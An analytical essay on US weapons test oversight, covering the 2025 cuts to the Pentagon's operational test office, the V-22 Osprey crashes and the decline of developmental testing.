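The auditors replied that the extra testing left fewer unknowns before the Pentagon committed to large-scale production. They thought the quarrels arose because the services were usually willing to accept more risk than the office was. They added that buyers tended to see testing as something outsiders imposed, though it could have helped them find problems and run a better programme.

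This is only a partial reply, because a programme manager can accept that almost any additional test reduces uncertainty and still think the reduction too small to justify the expense. The auditors conceded that they could not tell whether the extra information had been worth its cost, or even whether decision-makers had needed it. In hindsight, the Javelin test looks well worth its cost, but for several other programmes the study records only that testing had reduced or would reduce uncertainty, and reports no faults found or decisions changed.

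The choice of cases also favoured the office. The auditors included only weapons that both the office and the main service test agency had identified as affected by its actions, so the effect they found in all 13 cannot show how often the office made a difference across the roughly 200 programmes it oversaw. They had no comparison group of similar weapons without an independent overseer, so they had to rely on participants' accounts of what would otherwise have happened, though even officials who disliked the office agreed that it had changed the tests. The study could also have missed benefits, because services may have planned better tests knowing that the office would read the plans, and the auditors could not measure that.

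### Production despite a bad report

Like the C-17, the M1A2 tank and Joint STARS went ahead after unfavourable reports. In the M1A2's operational test in 1993, the turret moved without a command, hot surfaces burned people who touched them, and a heavy machine gun fired by accident. The Army's testers found the tank suitable, but the office found it unsuitable and unsafe. The Pentagon still approved full-rate production. It also approved full-rate production of Joint STARS, which had met only 18 of the 71 performance criteria in its test and needed further testing on the other 53.

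The office still had some effect on the tank after losing that argument. The Army said that more operational testing was unnecessary, but the Secretary of Defense required it in a letter sent to Congress with the office's report. The turret moved by itself again in 1995, and the Army suspended the test to make more changes. Trials resumed in July 1996, and testers saw no repeat of the safety problems.

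The services disputed whether the office had any authority over these later tests. GAO recommended that the office approve the plans for those tests and report the results to Congress. The Pentagon agreed only in part, saying the annual report was enough for most weapons.

The office's authorised staff for operational testing also fell from 48 in fiscal 1990 to 41 in fiscal 1997, while the number of programmes it oversaw rose from 186 to 219. The office had itself chosen to oversee about one in eight of the programmes on its 1996 list.

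### The order of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a much larger cut. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) limited the office to 30 civilian posts and 15 military personnel, with no more than one member of the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of career officials. It put the office's senior executives on leave. Within seven days, dismissal notices were to go out and contracts for support staff were to end. The office could ask for contractors again after 60 days. Carroll Quade, who had run test and evaluation for the Navy, became acting director.

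News reports at the time described a cut from 94 people to 46, counting both civilians and military personnel. The office issued six rounds of dismissal notices between June and October, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), and a temporary budget law then paused such dismissals across the government in November.

Hegseth wrote in his order that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He said the order would save more than $300 million a year. Congress had provided nearly $350 million for operational test and evaluation in fiscal 2025, DefenseScoop reported. If each of 60 lost posts had cost $250,000 a year, cutting them would save only $15 million, so most of the savings would have to come from contracts and other spending.

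The main argument for the cuts is speed. When Hegseth announced a wider overhaul of weapons buying in November 2025, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." While a new weapon goes through a long test programme, troops have to fight with the old one. Supporters could also cite the M1A2, which the Army fixed after production had begun, though it took a test the Army had wanted to skip to show that the first repairs had failed.

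Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging" and doubted that so few people could oversee the most important programmes. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* (DOT&E is the test office) objected especially to the loss of contractors, because they had filled gaps in the staff's expertise.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the department for an explanation. Quade replied on 5 August 2025, acknowledging that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had been involved in the internal review. A year later Warren was still asking for the analysis behind the order.

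### The audit of June 2026

GAO, by now called the Government Accountability Office, examined the results at the request of a Senate committee. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) counts authorised civilian posts before the order, just after it, and seven months later:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
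| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Press accounts of the same audit give a higher starting figure. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports 126 civilian posts before the order, 106 of them filled. Both counts fall to 30 after the order. Most of the posts restored since then went to space and cyber. The land warfare group, the largest before the order, had regained one of its 15 lost posts by January.

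The number of programmes on the office's oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. It had been between 237 and 266 in each of the previous four years. The lack of staff does not explain the whole drop. Military Times reported from the audit that some programmes had finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and the office had decided that some no longer needed its oversight. The last reason is the hardest to interpret, because an office that has lost half its people may raise its threshold for what needs oversight.

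Staff told the auditors that they now each covered more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know well, or both. Electronic warfare was a particular gap. When the support contract stopped, they lost access for about two months to test data in a contractor-run repository. They also had less of the secure office space needed for classified work.

The loss of senior posts also weakened the office, though less obviously. Its deputy directors had ranked roughly level with two-star generals, which helped them in arguments with the people in charge of a weapon. After the order, ordinary programme staff took on the deputies' work alongside their own.

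GAO concluded that the cuts limited how deeply and widely the office could oversee testing. Staff believed the cuts had also raised the chance of troops receiving weapons with unrecorded faults, but GAO did not identify a weapon with which this had happened. Much of its evidence came from interviews with the remaining staff, who had reason to dislike the cuts, although the staffing figures support their account. It was also early to look for failures in the field, since a test skipped in 2025 might not matter until the weapon was used in combat.

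The staffing figures support one good argument for the defenders of the cuts, which is that a small office had been effective before. In January 2026 the office had nearly four programmes on its list for each authorised civilian post, compared with about three before the order. In 1997, when GAO praised its influence, it had more than five for each authorised member of its operational testing staff. The comparison is rough, because the 1997 count left out the staff for live-fire testing and nine of the 45 posts in 2026 belonged to a cyber programme. Even so, the number of posts alone does not show how much the office lost. The sudden departure of people who knew the weapons, and the break in contractor support, may have done more harm than the reduction in posts.

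### What the law protected

The order did not change the Director's direct reporting line to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. Congress had protected that line in detail but given much weaker protection to the staff, money and range of programmes that make a report worth reading.

When Hegseth signed the order, section 139 of the U.S. Code already entitled the Director to "sufficient professional staff", but it set no minimum number and did not specify who would decide what was sufficient. Hegseth could therefore argue that 30 civilians were enough for the office's "core statutory function", and critics had no legal minimum to cite in response. The office also had its own budget line, which let Congress see a cut but did not prevent one.

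Congress responded in the defence act for fiscal 2026, passed in December 2025. The current text, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, makes the Secretary responsible for requesting enough money for the Director's duties. The Secretary must also provide enough for contracts with federally funded research centres, which can help plan tests and analyse data. Both duties still depend on someone's judgment of what is enough.

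The same act gave the Director a new duty to ensure that operational testing "supports" the objectives of the defence acquisition system. The law still describes the Director as independent of acquisition officials. But an official who wanted a quicker test could now argue that the Director has a legal duty to help, which is the kind of pressure Congress created the office to resist.

The law also requires the office to oversee only major programmes and any others that the Director designates. The Pentagon has increasingly used a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition, which skips some of the usual steps. In fiscal 2024 Congress provided $10.6 million for the office to oversee more of these programmes, yet in February 2026 only 15 of about 110 were on its oversight list. Staff told the auditors that the services might use the fast route to avoid operational and live-fire tests.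 The Director can designate such a programme, but the office then needs staff to oversee it. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of these programmes.

By 31 July 2026 the office had also removed its unclassified annual reports from its website. On 12 August, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth, asking him to restore the reports and reverse the staff cuts. Their letter included 26 questions, one of which was who had calculated the $300 million saving (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) covered the dispute, and POGO put copies of the reports in its own archive.

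Warren and Norcross wrote that Congress had always intended the public to have an unclassified report. But section 139 requires an unclassified version only for Congress and does not mention a website. The Pentagon could meet that requirement while making the reports much less useful to everyone outside Congress.

In a statement accompanying the 2026 spending act, Congress told the office to explain within 60 days how the reorganisation had affected testing. As of May 2026, the office had not done so.

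Legislators then turned to the defence bill for fiscal 2027. A House version reproduced by Bill Sponsor would require "a sufficient number of Deputy Directors", all from the Senior Executive Service. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a later text dated 8 December that was not yet law, adds a provision on the availability of annual reports to the same section.

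## The V-22 Osprey and the hazard that fell between two tests

Even testers who are independent of the builder can together fail to cover every hazard. The V-22 Osprey was one of the 13 weapons in GAO's 1997 study, so the operational test office had been involved with it for years when an Osprey crashed during operational evaluation in April 2000, killing 19 Marines. Engineers had put the probable cause on their list of hazards in 1995, but they ended their tests of it early.

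The V-22 is a tiltrotor. Its large wingtip rotors point upwards for take-off and landing and swing forward in flight to work as propellers, so it can fly faster and farther than a helicopter. Bell and Boeing developed it, and the Marine Corps planned to buy 360 to carry troops into battle. The Pentagon approved the first small production run in April 1997. GAO reported that year that the decision relied largely on early trials that the operational test office called "extremely artificial".

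### Vortex ring state

A rotor holds an aircraft up by pushing air down. If the aircraft descends fast with little forward speed, it sinks into the air it has just pushed down. Once the air coming up around the rotor moves about as fast as the air going down through it, the rotor loses lift. Engineers call this vortex ring state. A pilot's natural reaction is to add power, which makes it worse. The pilot can recover by lowering the nose and gaining forward speed, but the aircraft loses height in the process.

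A helicopter that gets into this state near the ground usually lands hard. On the V-22, one rotor can lose lift while the other keeps it, and the aircraft then rolls over. The Panel to Review the V-22 Program, which the Secretary of Defense appointed in December 2000, found that the pilot or the automatic controls could make the roll worse by trying to correct it.

In 1995, the programme's safety engineers recorded a loss of rotor lift as a potentially catastrophic but remote risk. They did not mention a roll, and the only safeguard they listed was "Training".

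### The tests that engineers cut

Developmental flight tests began in February 1997 and immediately fell behind schedule. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001) describes how the programme rearranged them several times to recover time and money. One group of tests, which included the work on vortex ring state, examined how the aircraft handled at various speeds, weights and rates of descent. Engineers planned 103 test conditions for this group, cut them to 49 and flew 33. The last 16 they dropped were for a heavily loaded aircraft at 0, 40 and 80 knots. They also decided to wait until after the operational evaluation to map the combinations of height and speed that pilots must avoid.

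Only some of those 103 conditions were fast descents. According to the review panel, test pilots had collected only ten data points below 40 knots (74 kilometres an hour) before the crash, seven of them while sinking faster than 800 feet (about 240 metres) a minute. The fastest of these descents was 1,700 feet a minute. The pilots' manual warned against exceeding 800 feet a minute at such low speeds, and the flights were meant to check that this limit was safe.

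At that point the Naval Air Systems Command, which was responsible for the developmental tests, asked whether the operational testers could work within the limit. They said they could, and the command decided not to test beyond it. Its engineers therefore never learned how the V-22 behaved in vortex ring state or whether pilots would get any warning. A Marine Corps source later told Lewis, a FlightGlobal reporter, that the conditions in the crash were "outside the flight envelope of any aircraft", meaning beyond the conditions in which anyone should fly. That is a good reason for the limit, but pilots under pressure do exceed limits.

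The warning about vortex ring state was in the wrong section of the emergency procedures. Naval pilots call this hazard "power settling" and use "settling with power" for a simple shortage of engine power, which is less serious. Army pilots use the terms the other way round. The engineer who wrote the warning had trained in the Army, and the warning ended up under the heading for a power shortage. The flight clearance for the evaluation did not mention vortex ring state.

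### The waivers

The V-22 also had many known faults when it entered operational evaluation. The Program Executive Officer, the Navy official above the programme manager, certified the aircraft as ready while asking for waivers to postpone 22 major requirements. The director of air warfare on the staff of the Chief of Naval Operations granted them in September 1999, along with 24 for lesser faults. Among other things, the aircraft could not fly in icing conditions or practise air combat manoeuvres, and it broke down too often. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *V-22 Osprey Joint Advanced Vertical Aircraft* (2000) lists all the waivers, though GAO counted 21 requests rather than 22.

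A waiver postponed a requirement until later tests, most of which would come after the full-rate production decision due in December 2000. The programme office hoped to bring that decision forward to October. The Inspector General concluded that officials had accepted more risk because a delay might cost them their funding. The Navy denied that any of the deficiencies were major, although its own developmental test team had called them major. According to FlightGlobal, the Marine Corps pointed out that the aircraft had met all but 17 of 243 minimum requirements when the evaluation began.

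None of the waived requirements concerned vortex ring state. Officials can waive a requirement only after someone has noticed that the aircraft does not meet it, and no requirement covered a pilot descending too fast. The waivers are good evidence that the program was rushed, but they are not the reason this hazard got through testing.

### The crash near Marana

On the night of 8 April 2000, two V-22s approached a small airport near Marana, Arizona, which stood in for a remote landing site. Lieutenant General Fred McCorkle, the head of Marine Corps aviation, explained the accident investigation's findings in the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000). The co-pilot of the leading aircraft had dropped something, perhaps a map, and spent about 25 seconds trying to pick it up. The pair started down late and began their final approach 2,000 feet too high, with a tailwind. The leader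 descended steeply instead of going around for another try.

The second crew tried to keep up. At about 300 feet they were flying at 40 knots and sinking at more than 2,000 feet a minute, two and a half times the limit. The pilot banked slightly to get back into position behind the leader. One rotor most likely lost its lift, and the aircraft rolled and hit the ground upside down. Four crew members and 15 passengers died.

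The investigators blamed the fast descent at low forward speed and the leading crew's poor coordination. McCorkle said that vortex ring state was nothing new and could happen to any helicopter. The investigators agreed but thought the V-22 was less forgiving, because a helicopter would probably have hit the ground upright. McCorkle disputed this, citing the violent crash of a conventional helicopter in Korea that had killed 17 Marines.

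In tests after the crash, pilots entered vortex ring state seven times, always flying below 40 knots and descending at 2,600 to 3,900 feet a minute. The old limit of 800 feet a minute therefore had a wide margin, and the missing earlier tests might not have led to a stricter one. But the test pilots also noticed less of the shaking that warns a helicopter pilot. If the operational crews had known that the aircraft might roll without warning, they would have had a much stronger reason to abandon a bad approach. By July, according to McCorkle, every V-22 pilot was watching the rate of descent.

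Information also failed to travel in the other direction. On at least two other occasions in the evaluation, pilots flying in formation had felt the aircraft roll without a command but did not file hazard reports. Developmental testers had made only four formation flights, totaling 11.7 hours, so the investigators could not rule out that disturbed air from the leading aircraft had contributed to the crash.

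### Two verdicts and a second crash

The evaluation resumed and ended in July. In October the Navy's operational testers found the V-22 effective and suitable for use from land, as Dady reported in *MV-22 Deemed Operationally Effective, Suitable*. The Pentagon's operational test office reported on 17 November that it was effective but not suitable. Both had used the same numbers, a Department of Defense (2000) briefer told reporters. The review panel reproduced the main ones, with separate figures for the period after 22 February, when the test team had dealt with some of the early production defects:

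| Measure | Required | Whole evaluation | After 22 February 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight hours between failures of any kind | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Flight hours between aborted missions | 17.0 | 13.9 | 18.0 |
| Missions completed without an abort | 85% | 81% | 85% |

The V-22 had met all 13 of its key performance requirements, and by the end it was completing enough missions. But it needed 18.6 hours of maintenance for each hour in the air, when the limit was 11.

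The operational test office wrote that engineers had known the V-22 might enter vortex ring state but had not expected the roll. It wanted more tests, including some with several aircraft close together, but still called the aircraft effective. On 30 November the Marine Corps announced that the V-22 was ready for full-rate production, citing 118 improvements (*MV-22 ready for Full-Rate Production*, 2000).

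Eleven days later another V-22 crashed on a night training flight in North Carolina, killing all four Marines aboard. A wire had rubbed through a hydraulic line in a cramped engine housing that maintenance crews could not fully inspect. The pilot followed procedure and pressed the flight control reset button more than once. A software flaw that had gone unnoticed for over four years then made the aircraft uncontrollable. Boeing had never tested the software with that hydraulic failure.

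Operational testers had come close to finding the flaw. In February 2000 a similar hydraulic line failed on one of their aircraft just after take-off. The pilot landed at once on the same runway and had no time to press the reset button. Mechanics replaced the line, and the aircraft went back into service. The evaluation recorded 170 hydraulic power faults, more than any other kind of failure, but mechanics' repair forms did not normally reach the programme's safety engineers.

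The panel advised the Pentagon in 2001 to keep the V-22 but to build as few as possible while engineers fixed it. Flights resumed in May 2002 under a new rule that each block of tests could begin only when the necessary earlier tests were complete. After checking the flight-control software, testers began with fast descents, according to the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E, 2003). In September 2005 the office judged the V-22 both effective and suitable, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production that month (DOT&E's *V-22 Osprey Joint Advanced Vertical Lift Aircraft*, 2005).

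The later record is mixed. GAO testified to Congress in 2009 that unreliable parts still kept too many V-22s on the ground (House Oversight Committee, 2012). GAO also found that the V-22's rate of serious accidents from 2015 to 2024 was generally higher than that of other Navy and Air Force aircraft (Defense One, 2025).

### The division of testing or the schedule

Some of the evidence suggests that neither group of testers took responsibility for the hazard. Operational testers fly within the limits that developmental testers have cleared, and the panel wrote that they should not be the ones to discover major safety problems. The developmental testers stopped when the operational testers accepted the limit. Each group had reason to think the other had dealt with the hazard, and nobody studied what would happen if a busy crew broke the limit at night, close to the ground and behind another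 aircraft. The panel suspected that the root cause was poor communication among engineers and between engineers and pilots.

But the developmental testers were formally responsible for this hazard, since their job was to find the limits of safe flight. They had planned more tests and then cut the larger group of handling tests to make up for cost overruns and delays. A single test organisation working for the same programme manager would have had the same deadline and budget. The software flaw is also hard to blame on the division of testing, since it got through Boeing's own laboratory.

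General James Davis, a panel member, compared the V-22 with the F-16 in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Report of the Panel to Review the V-22 Program* (2002). He said F-16 testers had explored the edges of the flight envelope, not just the part they needed to reach operational evaluation. The Air Force already had a separate operational test agency when it developed the F-16, so separation alone does not stop engineers from testing thoroughly.

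Schedule pressure does not explain everything either. The operational test office noted that the armed services had historically not examined this kind of descent in other military rotorcraft and had relied on general limits. A programme with plenty of time might have done the same. Another panel member, Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, told the senators that testing had become "a case of filling out a report card", with cancellation as the penalty for a bad mark. GAO likewise found that managers had reasons to postpone difficult tests. Dividing testing can add to schedule pressure, because managers whose programme's survival depends on a formal test at the end will be tempted to do only what is needed to get there.

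On balance, the schedule better explains why the programme cut tests, and the division of testing helps explain why nobody restored them. We can't tell from one aircraft how often a combined team would have done better.

### A rule for entering operational testing

The Navy already required a flight readiness review before the test, and the V-22 had to meet set criteria or obtain waivers. But officials responsible for delivering the aircraft requested the waivers and certified it as ready, and another Navy official approved the waivers. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approved the test plan, though that approval did not determine whether the aircraft was ready to begin the test.

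Forbidding waivers would have delayed the evaluation over icing and cargo equipment and still missed vortex ring state. A more useful rule would have required developmental testers to take each potentially catastrophic hazard on the list and show what happens at the limit and beyond it, or state in writing that they did not know. Where they did not know, operational testers would have had to accept the gap explicitly or restrict their flights until someone had filled it.

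Under such a rule, the Navy would have had to respond to the 1995 record with either more descent tests or a more cautious evaluation. For example, the Navy could have kept passengers off night assault flights, which would have saved 15 of the 19 lives lost at Marana. The panel later asked whether such tests needed real troops aboard. Leaving them out makes a test less realistic, but crews can practise an approach without passengers first. More descent tests would have taken time. In early 2001, GAO expected the follow-up work to last into 2002. Full-rate production began nearly five years late, though much of that delay was spent repairing other faults.

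The rule would probably not have prevented the North Carolina crash, because nobody had listed the software flaw as a hazard. It could also require too much testing. By January 2001 the V-22's safety engineers had closed 80 records rated the same as the 1995 one, potentially catastrophic but remote, and the panel thought the ratings too crude to guide decisions. Testing all 80 hazards up to and past their limits would have been slow and sometimes dangerous. A narrower rule could cover only hazards whose only safeguard is correct behavior by the user.

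## The decline of developmental testing and the proposals to merge the two

The 1983 law protected operational testing but gave no similar protection to the officials who oversaw developmental test and evaluation (DT&E). They stayed inside the acquisition organisation, and the Pentagon closed their office in 1999. Yet developmental testing typically makes up more than 80% of a programme's testing, according to *What Happened to DT&E?* (Hutchison, 2014). Hutchison had been second in command of the office after Congress revived it, so he was partly arguing for his own field.

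### How the office lost its standing

In November 1983 two Pentagon officials, David Cooke and Richard DeLauer, proposed that operational testing should mean field tests of production weapons in the form that troops would use, and that every earlier test, whether in a laboratory or in the field, should count as developmental. That gave the developmental office the bigger job, and until 1999 the office also controlled most of the testing money in the Secretary's office. Congress took live-fire testing away from it in 1994. But according to the National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998), major programmes in the late 1990s still needed both its approval and the operational test office's for their overall test plans.

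In May 1999 the Pentagon's acquisition chief, Jacques Gansler, and its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, Philip Coyle, sent Defense Secretary William Cohen a plan to close the developmental test office. They wanted testers to look for operational problems early in a weapon's life, when design flaws are cheap to fix, and they thought a stronger operational test office would make this happen. Cohen approved the plan on 7 June. The operational test office took over the test ranges and most of the money, and the remaining developmental staff joined a lower-ranking office under the acquisition chief.

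Under the plan, the operational test office could take over the ranges and the budget but not the oversight of early tests, because by law its Director could only advise on developmental testing. Hutchison thinks the decision began a decade of declining interest in developmental testing, both in the Secretary's office and within programmes.

The remaining staff moved down another level in 2002. The Defense Science Board's *Developmental Test & Evaluation* (2008) reported that no office under the Secretary had full responsibility for developmental testing. Generalists often did the work, and the Pentagon was gradually losing access to test data.

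### Half of new weapons fell short

The board had begun its study in 2007 because so many new weapons were doing badly in their initial operational tests. Evaluators had found about half of the programmes that completed the test since 2000 ineffective, unsuitable or both. Most of the problems were with suitability, above all reliability. *Implementing the 2007 Developmental Test & Evaluation Defense Science Board Results* (DiPetto, 2008), a presentation by the Pentagon's deputy director for developmental testing, put the rate of suitability failures as high as 80% for some kinds of system.

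Unreliable weapons are expensive as well as risky. The board cited a Pentagon study that found that operating and supporting a weapon accounts for two-thirds or more of its lifetime cost. Fixing the V-22's suitability problems had added five years and more than $1 billion to its development.

Results over the longer term had been better. *Cost of Unsuitability*, from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a federally funded research centre, found that evaluators had judged just over a quarter of major weapons tested between 1984 and 2006 unsuitable. In its report for fiscal 2004, the operational test office, DOT&E, counted 36 unsuitable systems out of 126 since 1983, and seven out of 14 in fiscal 2004 alone. If the longer count includes 2004, the rate in earlier years was 29 out of 112, or 26%. At a steady 26%, seven or more of 14 systems would be unsuitable by chance about one year in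 twenty, so the 2004 result was only modest evidence of a trend. The board's figure of about half covers more than one year, but it also counts weapons that failed on effectiveness.

Later figures were no better. *Summary of the National Research Council Report on “Reliability Growth”* (Cherry, Easterling and colleagues, 2015) reports that half of the 52 major systems the operational test office assessed between 2006 and 2011 missed their reliability thresholds. IDA found that 56% of systems tested from 1997 to 2013 met theirs, with no improvement over time. A system can miss a reliability threshold and still pass as suitable, so these figures do not form a single trend with the earlier ones, but they suggest that the problems of the early 2000s lasted at least a decade.

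### What the board blamed

The board put most of the blame on the loss of a practice called reliability growth. From the 1970s until the mid-1990s, engineers on many programmes tested a weapon from the start of development, fixed the causes of failures as they appeared, and tested again. In Pentagon data from 1980 to 1988, programmes using this method increased the average time between failures fourfold. Most programmes except those for aircraft gave it up in the mid-to-late 1990s. They relied instead on a test near the end of development to show that the weapon met its required reliability, when it was usually too late to change the design.

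At about the same time, Congress ordered cuts to the acquisition workforce in four successive defence acts, for fiscal years 1996 to 1999. The Pentagon cancelled many military standards, encouraged commercial ones, and gave contractors more control over testing. One acquisition centre had 50 reliability engineers in 1997 and five in 2007. The number of soldiers in Army developmental testing fell from 1,836 in 1991 to 61 in 2007, so engineers lost colleagues who knew how troops used equipment in the field. Air Force developmental testers wrote about 200 reports a year in the 1980s and about 50 a year from the mid-1990s.

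Weapons were also becoming more complex and contained much more software. On one joint programme, the initial contract had no suitability requirements, and the software crashed so often that testers abandoned the operational test.

### Whether weaker testing was the cause

DiPetto took the high failure rate as a sign of deficiencies in developmental testing. The board's evidence only partly supports that reading.

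Much of the damage came before the Pentagon closed the developmental office. Reliability growth work and many of the testers' jobs were already gone by June 1999. DOT&E cited a 2000 Defense Science Board finding that 80% of systems brought to operational test did not reach even half their required reliability. Engineers had designed those weapons well before the office closed.

The board reported that developmental testers also frequently found reliability problems, but that programmes often lacked the time or money to fix them before the operational test. Officials usually knew when a weapon they certified as ready was likely to fall short, and major suitability problems rarely delayed the test. The V-22, which started its operational evaluation with a long list of known faults, was therefore not unusual. In 2015 DOT&E was still complaining that many programmes entered operational testing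 with serious problems that earlier tests had revealed.

The Navy is a rough comparison because it cut its developmental testers by only 10% and kept them running tests instead of watching contractors run them. In 264 operational test events between fiscal 1999 and May 2007, its programmes were effective 86% of the time but suitable only 67% of the time. That may be better than the Pentagon's overall record, but the two counts cover different sets of tests. Most Navy and Air Force aircraft programmes had also kept reliability growth testing, yet many had high failure rates. The board blamed inadequate attention to the initial requirements and a failure to correct known problems.

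Early in its work, the board decided that better developmental testing could not make up for bad planning, and it widened the study to cover how programmes begin. It wrote that "no amount of testing will compensate" for a poor reliability plan. DOT&E reviewed the problem in 2007 and also pointed to vague requirements and weak contracts, along with developmental testing.

Weaker developmental testing probably made matters worse, since a programme with five reliability engineers will miss problems that 50 would catch. But the data can't show how much worse, because the staff cuts, the new contracts and the growth in software all came within a few years of each other. The penalty for failure was also small. All 52 systems that Cherry and colleagues counted went into full-rate production, including the half that had missed their reliability thresholds. A manager who expected that outcome had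 little reason to delay a programme for repairs.

### The office that Congress restored

In May 2009 the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act re-created a director of developmental testing. The director would approve developmental test plans, monitor major programmes and report to Congress every year. The act also created a matching director for systems engineering, the work of turning users' needs into a design that can meet them.

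The two offices soon gave some useful warnings, which GAO described in 2010. The developmental office supported an assessment that the C-5 transport aircraft's new engines and other upgrades had a high risk of failing their operational test. The systems engineering office found software and communications risks in the EA-18G, a Navy electronic warfare aircraft, and the programme delayed its operational test by six weeks to make fixes. Navy testers then found the aircraft suitable, though the operational test office did not. For the Global Hawk drone, the systems engineers predicted a probable failure and helped draw up a plan to improve its reliability, but the programme received no money to carry it out.

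The developmental office was much weaker than its operational counterpart. It could approve a plan and give advice, but the programme manager and the development contract determined how much developmental testing took place. The Pentagon put the office under the research and engineering organisation, which worked mainly on new technology. Most of the current and former officials GAO interviewed opposed this because they thought the office belonged closer to the programmes buying weapons. The first director took office nine months after the Pentagon set up the post. Nobody tracked how many of the office's recommendations the programmes followed, so Congress could not tell whether the office was improving weapons.

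A year later GAO's *Weapons Acquisition Reform* reported that the office had issued more guidance and was helping more programmes with their plans. But to oversee programmes in fiscal 2012, the office had $15.8 million and the operational test office had $60.4 million. Hutchison argued that forty years of attention to operational testing had encouraged programmes to aim at passing the final test, when they should have been finding and fixing faults before production.

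The developmental office lost its separate statutory authority in 2018 and regained some of its rank in 2022. IDA found no improvement in reliability up to 2013, but this is weak evidence about whether the 2009 reform worked, since many of the weapons tested by then had been in development for years.

### The Army's merged command

The Army responded to the division of testing by combining its developmental and operational evaluators in 1996 and bringing the two groups of testers together in 1999 under the Army Test and Evaluation Command. The Army Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, had argued that a single command would be more effective and efficient.

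Under the new arrangement, one person led the team for each weapon and could plan both kinds of test together, cutting out duplication. People inside and outside the command could see all the test information on a weapon in one computer system. This addressed the problem GAO had found with the Sergeant York gun, where each evaluator knew only part of the evidence.

The Defense Science Board wrote in 2008 that the merger had removed barriers and improved cooperation, but it did not show that the Army's weapons worked better as a result. The study charts how many Army systems met their reliability requirements, while for the Navy it gives the share of tests that ended in effective or suitable ratings. For the Air Force, it describes changes in staffing, money and reports but gives no pass rate. Because the measures differ, they cannot be used to tell which service's arrangement worked best.

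Even matching figures would be hard to interpret. In the late 1990s the Army also made government developmental testing optional for each programme, and it was losing nearly all of its soldier-testers. Those changes, rather than the merger, might explain a bad record after 1999, and they might have kept a good record from being better.

The Navy and Air Force kept developmental and operational testing in separate organisations but combined some of the work. Navy teams brought contractors, developmental testers and operational testers together in every phase of a programme, and the Air Force tested through combined test forces. The board concluded that integrated testing did not require a major reorganisation. It wanted the two groups of testers to plan tests together and share data but analyse it independently.

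Pentagon policy prevented operational testers from using data from a combined test until the operational test office had approved its part of the plan. Some contracts from the late 1990s also gave the government no right to see the contractor's test data, a problem that merging two government offices would not have solved.

The board was less sure where live-fire testing belonged. It thought the Pentagon might eventually move this work back to a rebuilt developmental office, because live-fire tests often begin with components and lead to design changes. But it acknowledged that the work seemed to benefit from being in the more powerful operational test office.

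### Three structures compared

Congress later asked for a study of how the Secretary's office oversees testing, including the option of a single integrated office. The Defense Science Board compared three structures in its 2024 report:

| Structure | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present offices | No new law; independent judgment of readiness for combat; developmental staff stay close to programmes | Operational test office remains apart from work on new technology and on missions that combine several services' weapons |
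| One Director of Test and Evaluation under the Secretary | One point of contact; more consistent guidance; direct advice to the Secretary on a weapon's maturity and its effectiveness | New law; loss of separate roles; developmental staff further from programmes; still apart from work on new technology |
| One office under the research chief | Brings together both kinds of testing, test facilities and new technology | New law; loss of an independent operational test office; possible damage to developmental testers' work with programmes |

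The board advised the Pentagon to keep its present structure. It thought a reorganisation was unlikely to make testing faster or more efficient, and it worried most that programmes and developmental testers would stop working together properly. In its view, a developmental tester helps mature a weapon, while an operational tester grades it. Engineers may be less open about early failures with an office that will later grade their work.

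That is a better reason for keeping the two testers apart than the board's general appeal to independence. A single Director of Test and Evaluation who reported directly to the Secretary could still be independent of the people who build and buy weapons. The board's independence objection is stronger against the third structure, which would put operational testing under an official responsible for developing new technology. That is close to the arrangement Congress ended in 1983, except that a different under secretary now oversees weapons buying.

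The board's caution about reorganising also has some precedent. In October 1977 the Pentagon moved responsibility for operational testing out of its research organisation, then moved it back in November 1978. Hutchison reports that officials had been unable to settle how to divide the staff and money.

But the board based its advice on expert judgment, not on measured outcomes. Its task force held eleven meetings and heard from test organisations, laboratories and industry. The developmental and operational test offices, which had the most to lose from a merger, both supplied advisers, and an official from the developmental office was the task force's executive secretary. The comparison of the three structures includes no figures on cost, delay or failure rates, and it does not draw on the Army's 25 years of experience with a merged command.

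The board cited a 2023 plan for operational testing as evidence that the existing offices could cooperate. Two under secretaries and the three service secretaries had endorsed the plan in writing, which shows that they agreed on goals, but not that testers shared data or that programmes ran better.

### A combined test without a merged office

After the cuts to the operational test office in May 2025, the Senate proposed another arrangement in its version of the fiscal 2026 defence bill. *After DOT&E* (Jones, 2025) describes it as an alternative route, initially for programmes that depend heavily on software. A programme would have one strategy for both developmental and operational testing and would collect data throughout development. The government would own the data, and the operational test office would have open access to them.

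But the office would lose the power to approve test plans in advance. Jones, who supports the idea, thinks the office should continuously assess whether the data are good enough instead of acting as a gatekeeper. Software changes too often for one large test at the end to establish much, and better access to data would remove one of the obstacles the board identified in 2008.

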